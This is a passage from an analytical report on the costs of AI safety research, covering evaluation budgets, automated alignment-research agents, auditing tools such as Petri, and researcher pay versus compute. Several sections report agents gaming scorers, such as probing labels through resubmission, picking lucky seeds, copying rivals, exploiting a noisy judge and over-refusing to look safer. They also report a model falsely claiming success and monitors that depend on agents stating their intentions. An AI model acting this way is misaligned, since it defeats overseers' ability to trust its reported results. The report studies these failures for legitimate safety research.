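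The effect also appears on shorter tasks. In the March study, models solved about 8% of the tasks only after AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the limit doubled. AISI gives the example of a model that might succeed 5% of the time with two million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a difference that could decide whether a developer treats the model as dangerous. In that example, success rises by about 5.4 points per doubling, so another ten points would take a limit of around 180 million tokens (author's estimate).

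A fixed token limit affects longer tasks most. AISI compared the fewest tokens agents used to complete tasks with the time skilled people need, and found that doubling the human time multiplies the tokens needed by roughly 1.6 to 2. For the best current models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of task they could complete 80% of the time from about 2 hours to about 14. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, because the longest task in the suite, as AISI described it in May, takes 12 hours.

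In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect outside cybersecurity. They gave six models up to 100 tasks from each of five benchmarks, with ten attempts per task and a limit of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt. Scores on hard mathematics, command-line tasks and expert questions kept rising well past the usual token limits. If every attempt had reached its limit, the tests would have cost about $47,000 per model at Opus prices (author's estimate), but many attempts must have ended sooner.

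More tokens don't always help. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within the usual token limit. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) found that telling models to reason more failed to improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program. In half of their attempts, McFadyen and colleagues told the model whether each answer was correct and let it try again. Such feedback is realistic for code that either passes its tests or fails, but less so for medical advice.

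Researchers can also misjudge where a curve will flatten. *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* reports that the team behind RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, was sure that scores would soon level off as agents made more attempts, but with more data the scores never quite did.

AISI now tests frontier models at several limits and reports how the score changes across them. If the score is still rising at the highest limit, it is only a lower bound on what the model can do. AISI is also trying to define a minimum informative budget, beyond which a model stops solving more tasks, and to predict the results of runs at high limits from runs at lower ones. Nobody yet knows how reliable such predictions will be.

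The security company Irregular proposed another guide, cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It is high when the token limit is too low for most attempts to finish, falls as the limit rises, and rises again when the extra tokens go mostly to attempts that have already gone wrong. An attacker would get the best value at the limit where cost per success is lowest, but a well-funded attacker might keep paying beyond it. McFadyen and colleagues therefore want results at both low and high limits, since low limits show what people with little money could do.

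AISI still uses a 2.5-million-token limit to track progress over time, although it knows this understates what models can do. The fixed limit lets AISI compare old and new models. Without it, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot estimate how long a task they can handle.

### What whole projects cost

Kapoor and colleagues ran nine models on nine agent benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The agents' 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000, or an average of $1.84 each. The average cost of a single benchmark run ranged from $13 for a set of data-analysis tasks to more than $450 for Online Mind2Web, which tests agents on websites. The team did not run Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because it would have cost about $20,000, half as much as all the other runs combined.

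The scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, also affects the cost. On Online Mind2Web, GPT-5 with one scaffold cost $171 and Claude Sonnet 4 with another cost $1,577, though their accuracy differed by only two percentage points. Mistakes add to the cost too. The team had to discard runs it had already paid for after finding that one scaffold's instructions included actual test examples.

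Charges for running the agents can be a small part of the total. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents that operate a desktop computer can notice and repair their own earlier mistakes. It lists $16,493 in commercial model charges, some of them estimated.

| Use of commercial models | Charges | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Running the agents | $2,849 | 17% |
| Judging the results | $8,640 | 52% |
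| Building the tasks and training data | $5,004 | 30% |

The project also used 9,322 GPU-hours, 1,152 for fine-tuning and the rest for running open-weight agents. The chips were AMD's, but at the H100 price used here the GPU-hours would cost about $32,500, twice the total commercial charges. The 2,050 hours of sandbox time would add about $2,000 even at a dollar an hour (author's estimates). Ten people also checked the errors by hand, and each was paid $100 per group of labels.

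Self-hosting an open-weight model did not save money. A task cost $1.41 with Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. With the three original open-weight agents, a task took 1 to 3.4 GPU-hours, which cost roughly $3.50 to $12 (author's estimate). Each model ran one task at a time on an eight-chip server, and the chips were probably idle much of the time.

### Cheaper models and dearer benchmarks

Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell about five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. They estimated this by fitting the cost of a benchmark run as a function of the model's score and the date. On GPQA-Diamond, the price fell 5.3-fold a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.4 to 11.5. On software engineering tasks, they had so few models that the data are consistent with no fall.

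Over the same period, the cost of running whichever model had the highest score rose by 3 to 18 times a year. The two trends are compatible because they follow different models. If a test costs $10 today, getting the same score next year could cost $1 to $2, while testing the new record holder could cost $30 to $180. Gundlach and colleagues explain the increase with an example in which inference becomes ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much inference, so the better score costs ten times as much.

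Safety evaluators are often in the second position because they need to test the newest models. Gundlach and colleagues report that one software benchmark now costs thousands of dollars to run on some models, and warn that such prices burden small academic groups.

Agent tests can also become more expensive because agents attempt larger tasks, which would cost more even if people did them. In *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Redwood Research separates this from spending more on the same task. Only spending more on the same task can explain rising costs on a fixed set of questions. In a separate analysis of agents, Redwood Research looked at the longest tasks that successive models could complete half the time and found that AI costs had not risen relative to human costs. The philosopher Toby Ord reached the opposite conclusion, so how much agents'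 progress depends on higher spending remains disputed.

### Tasks and human baselines

Comparisons of this kind require knowing how long a task takes a person. METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, pays skilled people to attempt its tasks and times them. In a comment on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of METR's researchers said these human baselines cost more than $150,000, excluding payments to task writers and the cost of the supporting software. Spread over the study's 170 tasks, that is at least $880 per task (author's estimate), enough for about 100 agent attempts of ten million tokens each.

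The researcher explained that METR made as few tasks as it could while keeping the error bars acceptable, because good tasks are expensive to create. Extra attempts by an agent cost less, but they do little to reduce the uncertainty that comes from having too few tasks.

Long tasks make the problem worse. At an assumed $100 an hour, one expert's attempt at The Last Ones would cost $2,000, as much as 23 attempts by Opus 4.6. A reliable baseline would need several experts. AISI has timed people on just over a third of its shorter cyber tasks and relies on experts' estimates for the rest. Only six of those tasks take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with the 2.5-million-token limit. Testers will need harder tasks, not only more compute, to measure how much further its ability extends. Models can help write these tasks or even run the tests themselves, as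 the next section describes.

Baselines also help evaluators choose a sensible token limit. Comparing an agent's spending with a person's requires a common unit, such as dollars (METR, 2026). On the assumption above, the $85 run costs about 4% of the expert's wages, so a low score at that limit would not show that the agent is uneconomic. Redwood Research found that capping spending at 1/32 of the human cost, or about $63 here, barely slowed progress in the length of tasks agents can complete.

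Researchers with small budgets can avoid many of these costs by reusing logs from other people's runs. Kapoor and colleagues found agents looking up a benchmark's answers online and using the wrong credit card to book flights, and they released the logs of all their attempts. Someone looking for a different kind of misbehaviour could search the same logs without running any agents. For new runs, $500 would pay for about 59 attempts of ten million tokens each with Opus 4.6 (author's estimate). That is enough to show that a behaviour occurs in a fifth of attempts, but not to detect a small difference between two models.

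## Automated safety research: Claude agents as alignment researchers

An AI agent that does research uses compute both for its own inference, as in the tests just described, and for the experiments it runs. The balance between the two depends mainly on the size of the models in the experiments.

### Nine agents on the weak-to-strong problem

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, published by Anthropic in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues tested nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents on weak-to-strong supervision. Each agent had its own sandbox, training code and access to a forum for sharing results, but no prescribed procedure. The agents had to train a strong model to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer, without any correct labels. They could send predictions as often as they liked to a remote server, which returned the performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the gap between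 weak and full supervision that they had closed.

Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days. They worked a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000 in compute and model charges, or $22 per agent-hour. The $18,000 appears to cover only this team, not the development runs or a second team of nine agents that started without assigned directions. If inference cost $4 per agent-hour, the rate Anthropic reports for a later study, that accounted for $3,200 of the total. The other $14,800 would buy about 4,200 H100-hours, or about five H100s for each agent throughout its work (author's estimates).

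The supervisor had half a billion parameters and the student four billion. Wen and colleagues chose this pair because the gap in ability was large, the supervisor still beat chance, and each fine-tuning run took less than two hours. Short runs matter because an agent uses the results of one experiment to design the next. In its 89-hour share of the total, an agent can finish about 44 two-hour runs in sequence. With a 70-billion-parameter student on the same chips, it would finish two or three (author's estimate).

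Agents that were each assigned a different research direction improved faster and ended up performing better than agents that chose their own. Most of the agents that chose their own settled on the same few ideas. Making agents follow a fixed sequence of planning, testing and training worsened their performance, because it led them to start full runs before they had checked an idea using little compute.

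The 0.97 is probably too high because the agents had unlimited submissions and were in effect tuning their methods on the test set. The best method also worked on mathematics and coding data after some retuning, but a second method worked only on mathematics.

In a harder test, the team chose a method with a PGR of 0.78 and tried it on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The method first records which answer the untrained student favours, under several wordings and in both orders. It then estimates when the weak supervisor is likely to be wrong, combines that estimate with the student's preferences to give each label a probability, and trains the student on those probabilities. The student's new predictions replace the old ones for another round. The method gained 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Sonnet's initial preferences were too weak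 to correct the labels. Wen and colleagues suspect they measured those preferences badly, because they recorded only a one-letter choice and left no room for reasoning.

The agents also cheated in ways the researchers had not predicted. In mathematics, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so they could ignore the supervisor. In coding, they ran the programs to see which ones worked. Some retrained a model with many random seeds and kept the one that happened to score highest. Others changed a single prediction, resubmitted, and inferred the correct label from whether the PGR rose or fell. The team found that only a limit of around ten submissions in hundreds of hours suppressed these tricks.

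### Ten alignment failures

The second study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), gave agents the more practical job of training known bad behaviours out of small open-weight models. It covered ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs) and prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document).

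Five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read earlier results, chose a method and described it in a short paper before seeing how it performed. A monitoring model read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model. The agent then had about 30 minutes on one H200 to train the target model, and a separate program scored it.

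A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closed. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of their scores on three to five benchmarks, which falls below the ordinary average when progress is uneven. Scores of 90%, 90% and 10%, for example, have an ordinary average of 63% but a geometric mean of 43%, and a single score of zero makes the geometric mean zero.

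The original version of the report, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gives the number of methods and the best score for each failure. The author estimated the training compute at 30 minutes per method.

| Failure | Target model | Methods tried | Gap closed | Training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Qwen 2B | 44 | 96% | $80 |
| Deception | Gemma 2B | 163 | 82% | $280 |
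| Prompt injection | Qwen 2B | 151 | 79% | $260 |
| Jailbreaks | Phi 3.8B | 152 | 67% | $270 |
| Social bias | Olmo 7B | 170 | 60% | $300 |
| Privacy violation | Phi 3.8B | 209 | 57% | $360 |
| Power seeking | Llama 3B | 162 | 41% | $280 |
| Hallucination | Llama 3B | 200 | 40% | $350 |
| Concealing uncertainty | Olmo 7B | 188 | 39% | $330 |
| Sycophancy | Qwen 2B | 221 | 26% | $390 |

The best methods also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw, and they worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. However, the best method for each of the ten failures lowered instruction-following scores, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases, although Anthropic had first announced that the fixes did not degrade capabilities. The capability check missed these drops because its samples were too small to detect drops of less than about 11 to 13 points. The revised report says only that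 the methods "largely" preserve capability.

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours per idea. The agents' best method won on all seven failures for which people submitted ideas, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But the people wrote one proposal and never saw a result, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. If random error in the score is two points, the best of 150 identical attempts will look about five points better than it is (author's estimate). Anthropic's headline comparison for deception, 85% for the agents against 20% for people, is also uneven, because the 20% is the average of six proposals. The best human proposal came much closer to the agents' score.

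### How an audit works

Benchmark questions are fixed, so the researchers also tested the models with Petri, Anthropic's open-source auditing tool. A person writes a seed, a short instruction that names the behaviour to look for. An auditor model uses the seed to create a scenario and writes the user's messages, adapting them to the replies of the model being tested. A judge model then scores the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10.

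An audit with n turns needs at least 2n + 1 model calls: n to the auditor, n to the target and one to the judge. Compute grows faster than the number of calls because the auditor rereads the conversation at every turn.

| Turns | Model calls | Cost per audit | Cost of 548 audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | $0.03 | $14 |
| 3 | 7 | $0.06 | $34 |
| 5 | 11 | $0.11 | $60 |
| 30 | 61 | $1.55 | $850 |

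These are the author's estimates, which assume 2,000 tokens of instructions, 500 tokens per message and the prices used earlier for debates, and exclude the cost of running the target. Chen and colleagues used one, three and five turns in the main study. For larger models, they audited every submitted checkpoint with 548 conversations in place of 30 to 50 separate benchmarks.

### From small models to large ones

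In the runs on larger models, twelve agents tried to fix ten failures at once, first in a 32B model and then in a 72B one. Each agent had eight H100s for seven days, for a total of 16,128 GPU-hours per run, slightly more than the 7B pretraining example in the first section.

| Cost | Ten failures separately, 2B to 7B | Ten failures together, 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Running the agents | $9,600 | $8,100 |
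| Chips for training | $2,900 | $56,000 |
| Testing the results | $2,900 | $20,000 |
| Total | $15,400 | $85,000 |

Chen and colleagues report the $4 an hour cost of running an agent. The rest is the author's estimate, which assumes that agents used all their allotted time, that testing a small model took another half hour on one chip, and that the audits had five turns. Inference is about 60% of the cost in the first column and 10% in the second. Training used at most 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP in the small study and at most 2.3 × 10²² FLOP in the 32B run.

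The large runs also used much of their compute after progress had stopped. The best 72B result came 80 hours before the run ended, and none of the next 112 submissions beat it. Those 80 hours of reserved chips would cost about $27,000 (author's estimate). In both runs, most rejected submissions failed because the model refused harmless requests more often, which is an easy way to look safer.

Anthropic released the code, so a researcher with a small budget can still use this approach on small models. Five agents working for six hours with one chip each would cost about $225 (author's estimate). A full 48-hour run on one failure would cost up to about $1,800.

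Anthropic also tried the method on one of its own models. Claude Sonnet 5 had 60 hours to improve an early checkpoint of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. The agent could change only the training data. It tested more than 50 datasets, and the best, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. If the model uses 300 billion parameters per token and each example has 1,000 tokens, one training run would cost about $100 even at a tenth of full chip speed (author's estimate). Outsiders could afford such a run but don't have access to the checkpoint.

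The near match with the released model covers only the ten failures the agent was optimizing against. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvement would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. They expect progress to slow on failures that appear only when an agent works for days, because each experiment would take much longer than half an hour.

### Model-written evaluations and investigator agents

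Petri extends an idea from *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022), which used language models to write test questions. Writing the questions takes very little compute. At the price assumed here, a thousand questions of 100 tokens each would cost $1.50, and writing ten times as many so that a filter can discard the worst would cost $15 (author's estimates).

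Bloom, another open-source tool from Anthropic, takes a description of one kind of behaviour and writes many prompts designed to elicit it. By default, Bloom does not adjust to earlier results, whereas a Petri auditor reacts to what the target has just said.

*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) added that adjustment. Its agent starts from one example of bad behaviour and proposes hypotheses about what triggers it. For each hypothesis, Bloom writes 20 harmful prompts, and the agent writes 20 harmless counterparts to catch excessive refusals. The agent sees the failure rates before it proposes more hypotheses. Ten rounds produce 2,000 to 2,400 prompts per behaviour. A second agent then fine-tunes the target with LoRA, adjusting the data mixture over 30 attempts. On a 7B model, those attempts would cost about $40 in chip time if each used two million tokens (author's estimate). Sycophancy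 on an outside benchmark fell from 68% to 42%. A Llama model improved much less, because the agent had to fill 85% of the training mixture with ordinary data to keep the model from losing other abilities.

Investigator agents have a less defined task, because nobody tells them which behaviour to look for. Agents of this kind produced the AuditBench success rates given earlier, for 56 models with hidden behaviours. An investigation that takes 50 steps and occupies two H100s for half an hour to run the 70B target would cost about $4.60, mostly for running the target. Ten attempts on each of the 56 models would cost $2,600, and repeating them with ten sets of tools would cost $26,000, more than it cost to build the models (author's estimates).

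### The cost of checking the results

Wen and colleagues say that understanding and verifying the agents' methods took them far less time than inventing them would have, but this covers only a few winning methods. The ten-failure study produced 1,601 methods, each with its own short paper. Spending 15 minutes on each would take a person about 400 hours. At the $150 an hour paid to the human researchers, that would cost about $60,000, roughly four times what the methods cost to produce (author's estimate).

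Chen and colleagues had a model do most of this reading, and it flagged cheating in 39 of the 1,601 transcripts. In 26 cases the agent had rerun an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. None of the 39 became a reported result. The monitoring model relied partly on agents stating their intentions in their reasoning, and the researchers warn that an agent trying to avoid detection might not state them.

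In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at AISI (2026) argue that checking could fail even if the agents are not sabotaging the work. They distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy ones, which have no clear standard of success. They are concerned about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. One such task may be deciding whether a good score on an honesty test means that a powerful model is safe.

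Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why an agent's errors could be harder to find than a person's. Training rewards work that reviewers approve, so the remaining errors tend to be the ones that reviewers miss. Agents also make mistakes that people rarely would, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" where the model under test can see it. Agents may later produce arguments that are too difficult for people to follow. Current models already misreport their work on hard tasks. In one test that Bowkis and colleagues cite, GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success on impossible coding tasks 29% of the time.

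Combining many results into one judgement creates another problem. Suppose each of five tests has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous model. If the tests are independent, all five will miss it about 0.03% of the time. If they share a flaw, perhaps because copies of the same model designed them, the figure could be as high as 20%. The overall conclusion could therefore be badly overconfident even if every individual result is correct. In most sciences, later work exposes such mistakes, but here that might happen only after a company has deployed the model.

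The research organisation Arcadia Impact has examined three of its own automated projects for problems like these. In each, four to six Claude agents typically worked for about 16 hours and submitted up to about 200 findings. At $4 per agent per hour, running five agents for 16 hours would cost $320. Reading 200 findings at ten minutes each would take a person about 33 hours (author's estimates).

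In the first project, agents taught a model sets of made-up concepts. The score rose steadily, and the researcher in charge thought the run had gone well. The team then paused copies of the agents' conversations and asked the agents what they were working on. One agent had abandoned its own work to copy a competitor, and another had submitted more than ten near-duplicates to exploit noise in the score.

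The second project aimed to plant a hidden behaviour that would survive further training. The agents reached the maximum score almost at once, so they devised harder tests themselves and found a method that passed them, which made this the most successful of the three projects. But their reports became so full of private shorthand that people struggled to follow them.

In the third project, agents wrote a blog post defending a claim about Claude's influence on safety researchers, and a language model judged it. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed, because the agents had worked out that the judge's scores were noisy and kept resubmitting the same text. People had trusted this run too much. When the team repeated the project, the researcher dismissed the whole run even though some agents had gathered new evidence.

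Readers have suggested ways to check that use fewer resources. One suggestion is to have an agent submit written instructions instead of a finished solution, then score what a second agent builds from them. Instructions clear enough for the second agent should also be clear enough for a person. Another reader doubted the interviews because asking an agent about its goals may change its answer. This reader preferred to rely on the record of what the agent did.

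A reply to *Automated alignment is harder than you think* disputes that people will become overconfident. It argues that readers who know AI-written research is unreliable will discount it, so a million AI papers might change their minds only as much as a few thousand human ones. The main loss would then be productivity. One response was to build software that displays each study's assumptions and reruns it with one click, which would show when several results depend on the same dataset. The person building prototypes had not yet found one useful enough to adopt. A specialist in testing physical AI systems argued that engineers can at least measure which situations a set of tests covers, though not whether the tests are relevant to alignment.

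*Can we safely automate alignment research* is more hopeful about experimental work, arguing that much of it resembles normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Chen and colleagues likewise say their problem is comparatively safe to automate because methods are judged by benchmarks chosen in advance. Their results show how much the choice of benchmark matters. When agents optimized a single prompt-injection benchmark, the best method closed 71% of the gap on it, but 2% and −12% on two others. Retraining that method and running the extra tests would take an hour or two of chip time, but someone still had to know which other tests to run.

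## Researchers' pay compared with compute

In most of the projects covered so far, people probably cost more than compute. An hour of a researcher's time at $150 costs as much as about 43 hours on an H100, so checking the agents' methods by hand would have cost more than producing them. Compute becomes the larger cost when each researcher runs enough chips continuously, and for someone on fellowship pay, fewer than ten can be enough.

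### What fellowships and companies pay

The Anthropic Fellows Program funds people to do AI safety research for four months, mostly with open-weight models and public paid services. For the cohorts that started in May and July 2026, Anthropic offered fellows $3,850 for a 40-hour week, or about $16,700 a month, and around $15,000 a month for compute. Pay and compute costs were therefore nearly equal.

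MATS, the training programme that Wong joined, pays less but has raised its compute allowance quickly. Its 12-week programme in summer 2026 offered a $15,000 stipend and a $12,000 compute budget. The autumn programme offered $5,000 a month in pay and $8,000 in compute. The programme that starts in January 2027 offers $6,400 a month in pay and up to $16,000 a month for compute on technical tracks. Compute's share of the two combined has therefore risen from 44% to as much as 71%. The compute figures are limits, and fellows may spend much less. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* also lists travel, housing and weekday meals, which raise the cost of each fellow above the stipend.

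Companies pay more. Chen and colleagues paid the researchers in their human comparison $150 an hour, which would be $312,000 a year for full-time work. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Annual Revenue Reportedly Reaches $4 Billion* cites visa filings from 2025 that list salaries of $300,000 to $690,000 for 14 technical employees at Anthropic and $200,000 to $530,000 for 29 at OpenAI. Pay varies widely even among Anthropic's fellowships. Business Today's *Anthropic opens applications for 2027 STEM & conceptual reasoning fellowships* reports that specialists who design difficult reasoning problems for Claude will earn $100,000 to $167,000 for four months, 1.5 to 2.5 times the pay of the safety fellows.

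### Which cost is larger

Renting one H100 around the clock at $3.49 an hour costs about $2,550 a month. A MATS stipend would cover the rent on 2.5 chips, an Anthropic Fellow's pay would cover 6.5, and full-time work at $150 an hour would cover about ten. Renting a standard eight-chip machine all month costs more than an Anthropic Fellow's pay.

The table uses the Anthropic Fellows' rate of $16,700 a month for every project and the compute costs from earlier sections. For the theory, insecure-code and weak-to-strong rows, those costs covered only the main runs. The table triples them because Wong's whole project used about three times as much compute as her reported runs. The months of work are this report's assumptions and the weakest part of the calculation.

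| Project | Months of work | Pay | Compute | Compute share | Share if pay halves | Share if compute rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory tested on random networks | 12 | $200,000 | $1,800 | 0.9% | 1.8% | 8% |
| Insecure-code experiment, one 32B model | 2 | $33,000 | $550 | 1.6% | 3% | 14% |
| Wong's reward hacking benchmark, 4B | 3 | $50,000 | $7,900 | 14% | 24% | 61% |
| Weak-to-strong study, ten pairs of models | 4 | $67,000 | $12,600 | 16% | 27% | 65% |
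| Nine agent benchmarks (Kapoor and colleagues) | 12 | $200,000 | $40,000 | 17% | 29% | 67% |
| Debate study (Kenton and colleagues) | 12 | $200,000 | $52,000 | 21% | 34% | 72% |
| Gemma Scope | 24 | $400,000 | $158,000 | 28% | 44% | 80% |
| Ten alignment failures, plus the 32B run | 12 | $200,000 | $100,000 | 33% | 50% | 83% |
| *Deep Ignorance* | 24 | $400,000 | $476,000 | 54% | 70% | 92% |

The Gemma Scope figure excludes storage and probably pilot runs. The *Deep Ignorance* figure is the value of the team's compute contract. The pay column excludes offices, benefits and supervision, and including them would lower compute's share in every case.

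On these assumptions, compute costs more than pay only for *Deep Ignorance*, which pretrained its models from scratch. Halving pay would make the two costs equal for the automated research. If compute costs rose tenfold, they would exceed pay in every row except the first two. A tenfold rise has this effect wherever compute now costs more than a tenth of pay, or about 9% of the total.

The break-even point, the combined months of work at which a team's pay equals its compute cost, does not depend on the assumed months. For Gemma Scope it is about nine and a half months, so pay was the larger cost if the team's combined work took longer than that, as seems likely. For *Deep Ignorance* it is about 28 months, which a team of several people could easily have passed, so the last row is less certain than it looks.

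Compute's share of the cost also depends on the assumed rate of pay. If Wong's project took three months, compute made up 29% of its cost at the current MATS stipend but only 9% at $150 an hour. The table's order reflects project size more than field. Some interpretability work needs only a one-dollar probe, and continuing to train a finished 6.9B model on altered text costs about $100. Pay would be almost the entire cost of either.

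Some studies also pay people other than the researchers. The human baselines for METR's tasks cost about as much as nine months of an Anthropic Fellow's pay, not counting the cost of running agents.

Some people in AI safety argue that needing $10,000 of compute would rarely make a worthwhile project not worth doing, since pay is usually far higher. The table supports this for small teams, as $10,000 equals 2.6 weeks of an Anthropic Fellow's pay, or 67 hours at $150 an hour. Critics reply that organisations think harder about hiring someone than about approving an experiment, and that some projects could spend the equivalent of a high annual salary on compute within a month. Both points can be true, because a single $10,000 experiment costs little compared with a year's pay, but a researcher who runs one every week spends $520,000 a year.

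### Agents at $4 an hour

Chen and colleagues paid people $150 an hour, which they compare with roughly $4 an hour for an AI agent. The $4 covers only inference, not the chips used to train and test the target model. Including those chips raises the cost to about $6.40 per agent-hour in the small-model study and $42 in the 32B run, where each agent had eight chips (author's estimates).

An agent at $4 an hour costs slightly more than one H100 at $3.49, so an agent that keeps two or more H100s busy costs less than its chips. If a person or an agent keeps eight H100s busy for a week, the chips cost $4,700 either way. The person costs another $6,000 for 40 hours, while the agent costs about $670 for 168 hours. Replacing the person with the agent cuts the labour cost by 89% but the total by only half, from $10,700 to $5,400 (author's estimates).

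The comparison also assumes the two are equally useful and leaves out the people who choose the benchmarks and check the results. Chen and colleagues describe a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

Four Claude Opus 5.5 agents spent 104 hours using Athanor, the system in which agents run their own training experiments, to train a 4B base model until its average score was about level with that of the developer's own instruction-trained version. Zhou and colleagues put the cost of the 3,086 GPU-hours at about $10,800 and the cost of the agents' inference at $1,074, or 9% of the total. That is about $26 for GPU time and $2.60 for inference per agent-hour (author's estimate).

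Inference cost so little partly because the agents spent 87% of their time waiting for jobs, during which they used no tokens. A typical turn of agent work lasted four seconds, while a typical reinforcement learning job took 1.6 hours and a full evaluation took 26 minutes. Nearly all the text the agents read also qualified for the discount on text already processed.

The campaign's $11,800 excludes the cost of building Athanor. If its eight authors had each spent just one month on it, their pay at the Anthropic Fellows' rate would have been about $134,000, 11 times the cost of the campaign (author's estimate). Other groups can now use the system without paying to build it.

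### Inside the frontier companies

At a large company, compute can cost far more than the people who use it. Giving one researcher 2,000 GPUs for a year, at $2 per GPU-hour, would cost about $35 million, roughly 50 times the highest salary in the visa filings. Doubling that salary would add only about 2% to the combined cost.

Anthropic's recent accounts show that it does spend more on compute than on payroll, though the gap is much smaller. According to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026), the company spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, or 58% of its operating expenses. In the first half of 2026 it spent $8.95 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude, while $2.38 billion went to serving paying customers.

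TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (2026) reports personnel costs of $4.8 billion for the first nine months of 2026, including $1.71 billion in the latest quarter. That leaves about $3.1 billion for the first half, when total compute cost 2.9 times as much as personnel, and compute for training, research and internal use cost 1.9 times as much. Nearly two-thirds of personnel costs in the latest quarter were stock. If the proportion was similar in the first half, total compute cost about eight times as much as pay and benefits excluding stock (author's estimates).

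These totals cover the whole company, including sales staff and the training of commercial models, so they do not show the balance between pay and compute within its safety teams. By these totals, 2,000 GPUs per researcher would also seem unusually generous. Anthropic has around 5,300 employees. A year of research and training compute at the first half's rate would supply that many GPUs, at $35 million per person, to about 340 people, even if none of it went to the main training runs (author's estimate).

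### Why the larger cost may not be the bottleneck

A bottleneck is whatever would speed up the research most if the team had more of it. If a team could buy any amount of labour or compute at a fixed price, it would shift money between them until an extra dollar spent on either helped equally. Compute might then be 5% or 95% of the cost without being the bottleneck. Bottlenecks develop when a team cannot shift its spending this way, for example because a grant covers only salaries, a cluster has a queue, or a company will not release a model.

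Compute that is a minor expense in a project's budget can still be costly if it arrives late. Suppose three researchers need an eight-chip machine for a week, at a cost of $4,700. If it arrives two months late and they have no other useful work, the delay costs $100,000 in pay at the Anthropic Fellows' rate.

Too little compute can also weaken a study's results, even when compute is the cheaper input. To save GPU time, Domingues and colleagues trained only one seed of each model, which limited what they could conclude, though their own time probably cost much more than the compute. A second seed would have cost about $9,400, less than two and a half weeks of one Anthropic Fellow's pay (author's estimate). Access to a model may not be for sale, as with GPT-4's parameters in the weak-to-strong experiments.

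Even companies with plenty of money face compute shortages. According to Muppidi and Hirsch, in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business*, Anthropic held about $132 billion in cash and readily accessible investments at the end of June 2026, yet its filing listed failure to secure enough computing power as a major risk. Tom's Hardware reports that the company buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. Because it cannot quickly buy more, its researchers may still have to compete for compute.

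The time researchers spend waiting gives a better indication of the bottleneck than cost does. If they wait for experiments for a fraction w of their time, and the rest of their work becomes s times faster, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / (w + (1 − w) / s)

Someone who spends half their time waiting and half writing code would finish only about 1.8 times as fast if coding became ten times faster. The Athanor agents worked only about 9% of the time, so even instantaneous thinking would have sped up the campaign by a factor of only about 1.1. Halving the length of every job would have sped it up by a factor of about 1.8 (author's estimates).

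Zhou and colleagues conclude that the clearest limit on Athanor was the number of different ideas the agents tried, although compute looks like the bottleneck by both cost and waiting time. Within an hour, all four agents had chosen the same public collection of reasoning examples as their main training data. They later tried two other approaches and dropped each after one round of experiments. The team's best score reached about 60 after $2,400, and the last six points cost another $8,000. Faster chips would have brought the agents to the same result sooner, but might not have led them to a better method.

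Paying for more human ideas may not solve this problem either. Chen and colleagues started some agents from ideas written by experienced safety researchers and let others choose their own direction. The human ideas did not improve the results, although human time, at $150 an hour, cost far more than an hour of any other input. However, all the agents had read the same survey of published research, which already gave them many human ideas, so the experiment tested only whether one more at the start would help.

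## External researchers' compute and the distance to frontier training

Most researchers outside the frontier companies use whatever hardware their institution owns, so they can rarely choose how to divide their money between people and chips. The best evidence on how much compute they have comes from surveys of AI researchers in general. These surveys are only a rough guide to what safety researchers can use, because safety researchers mostly study language models and often have separate funding.

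### What outside researchers have

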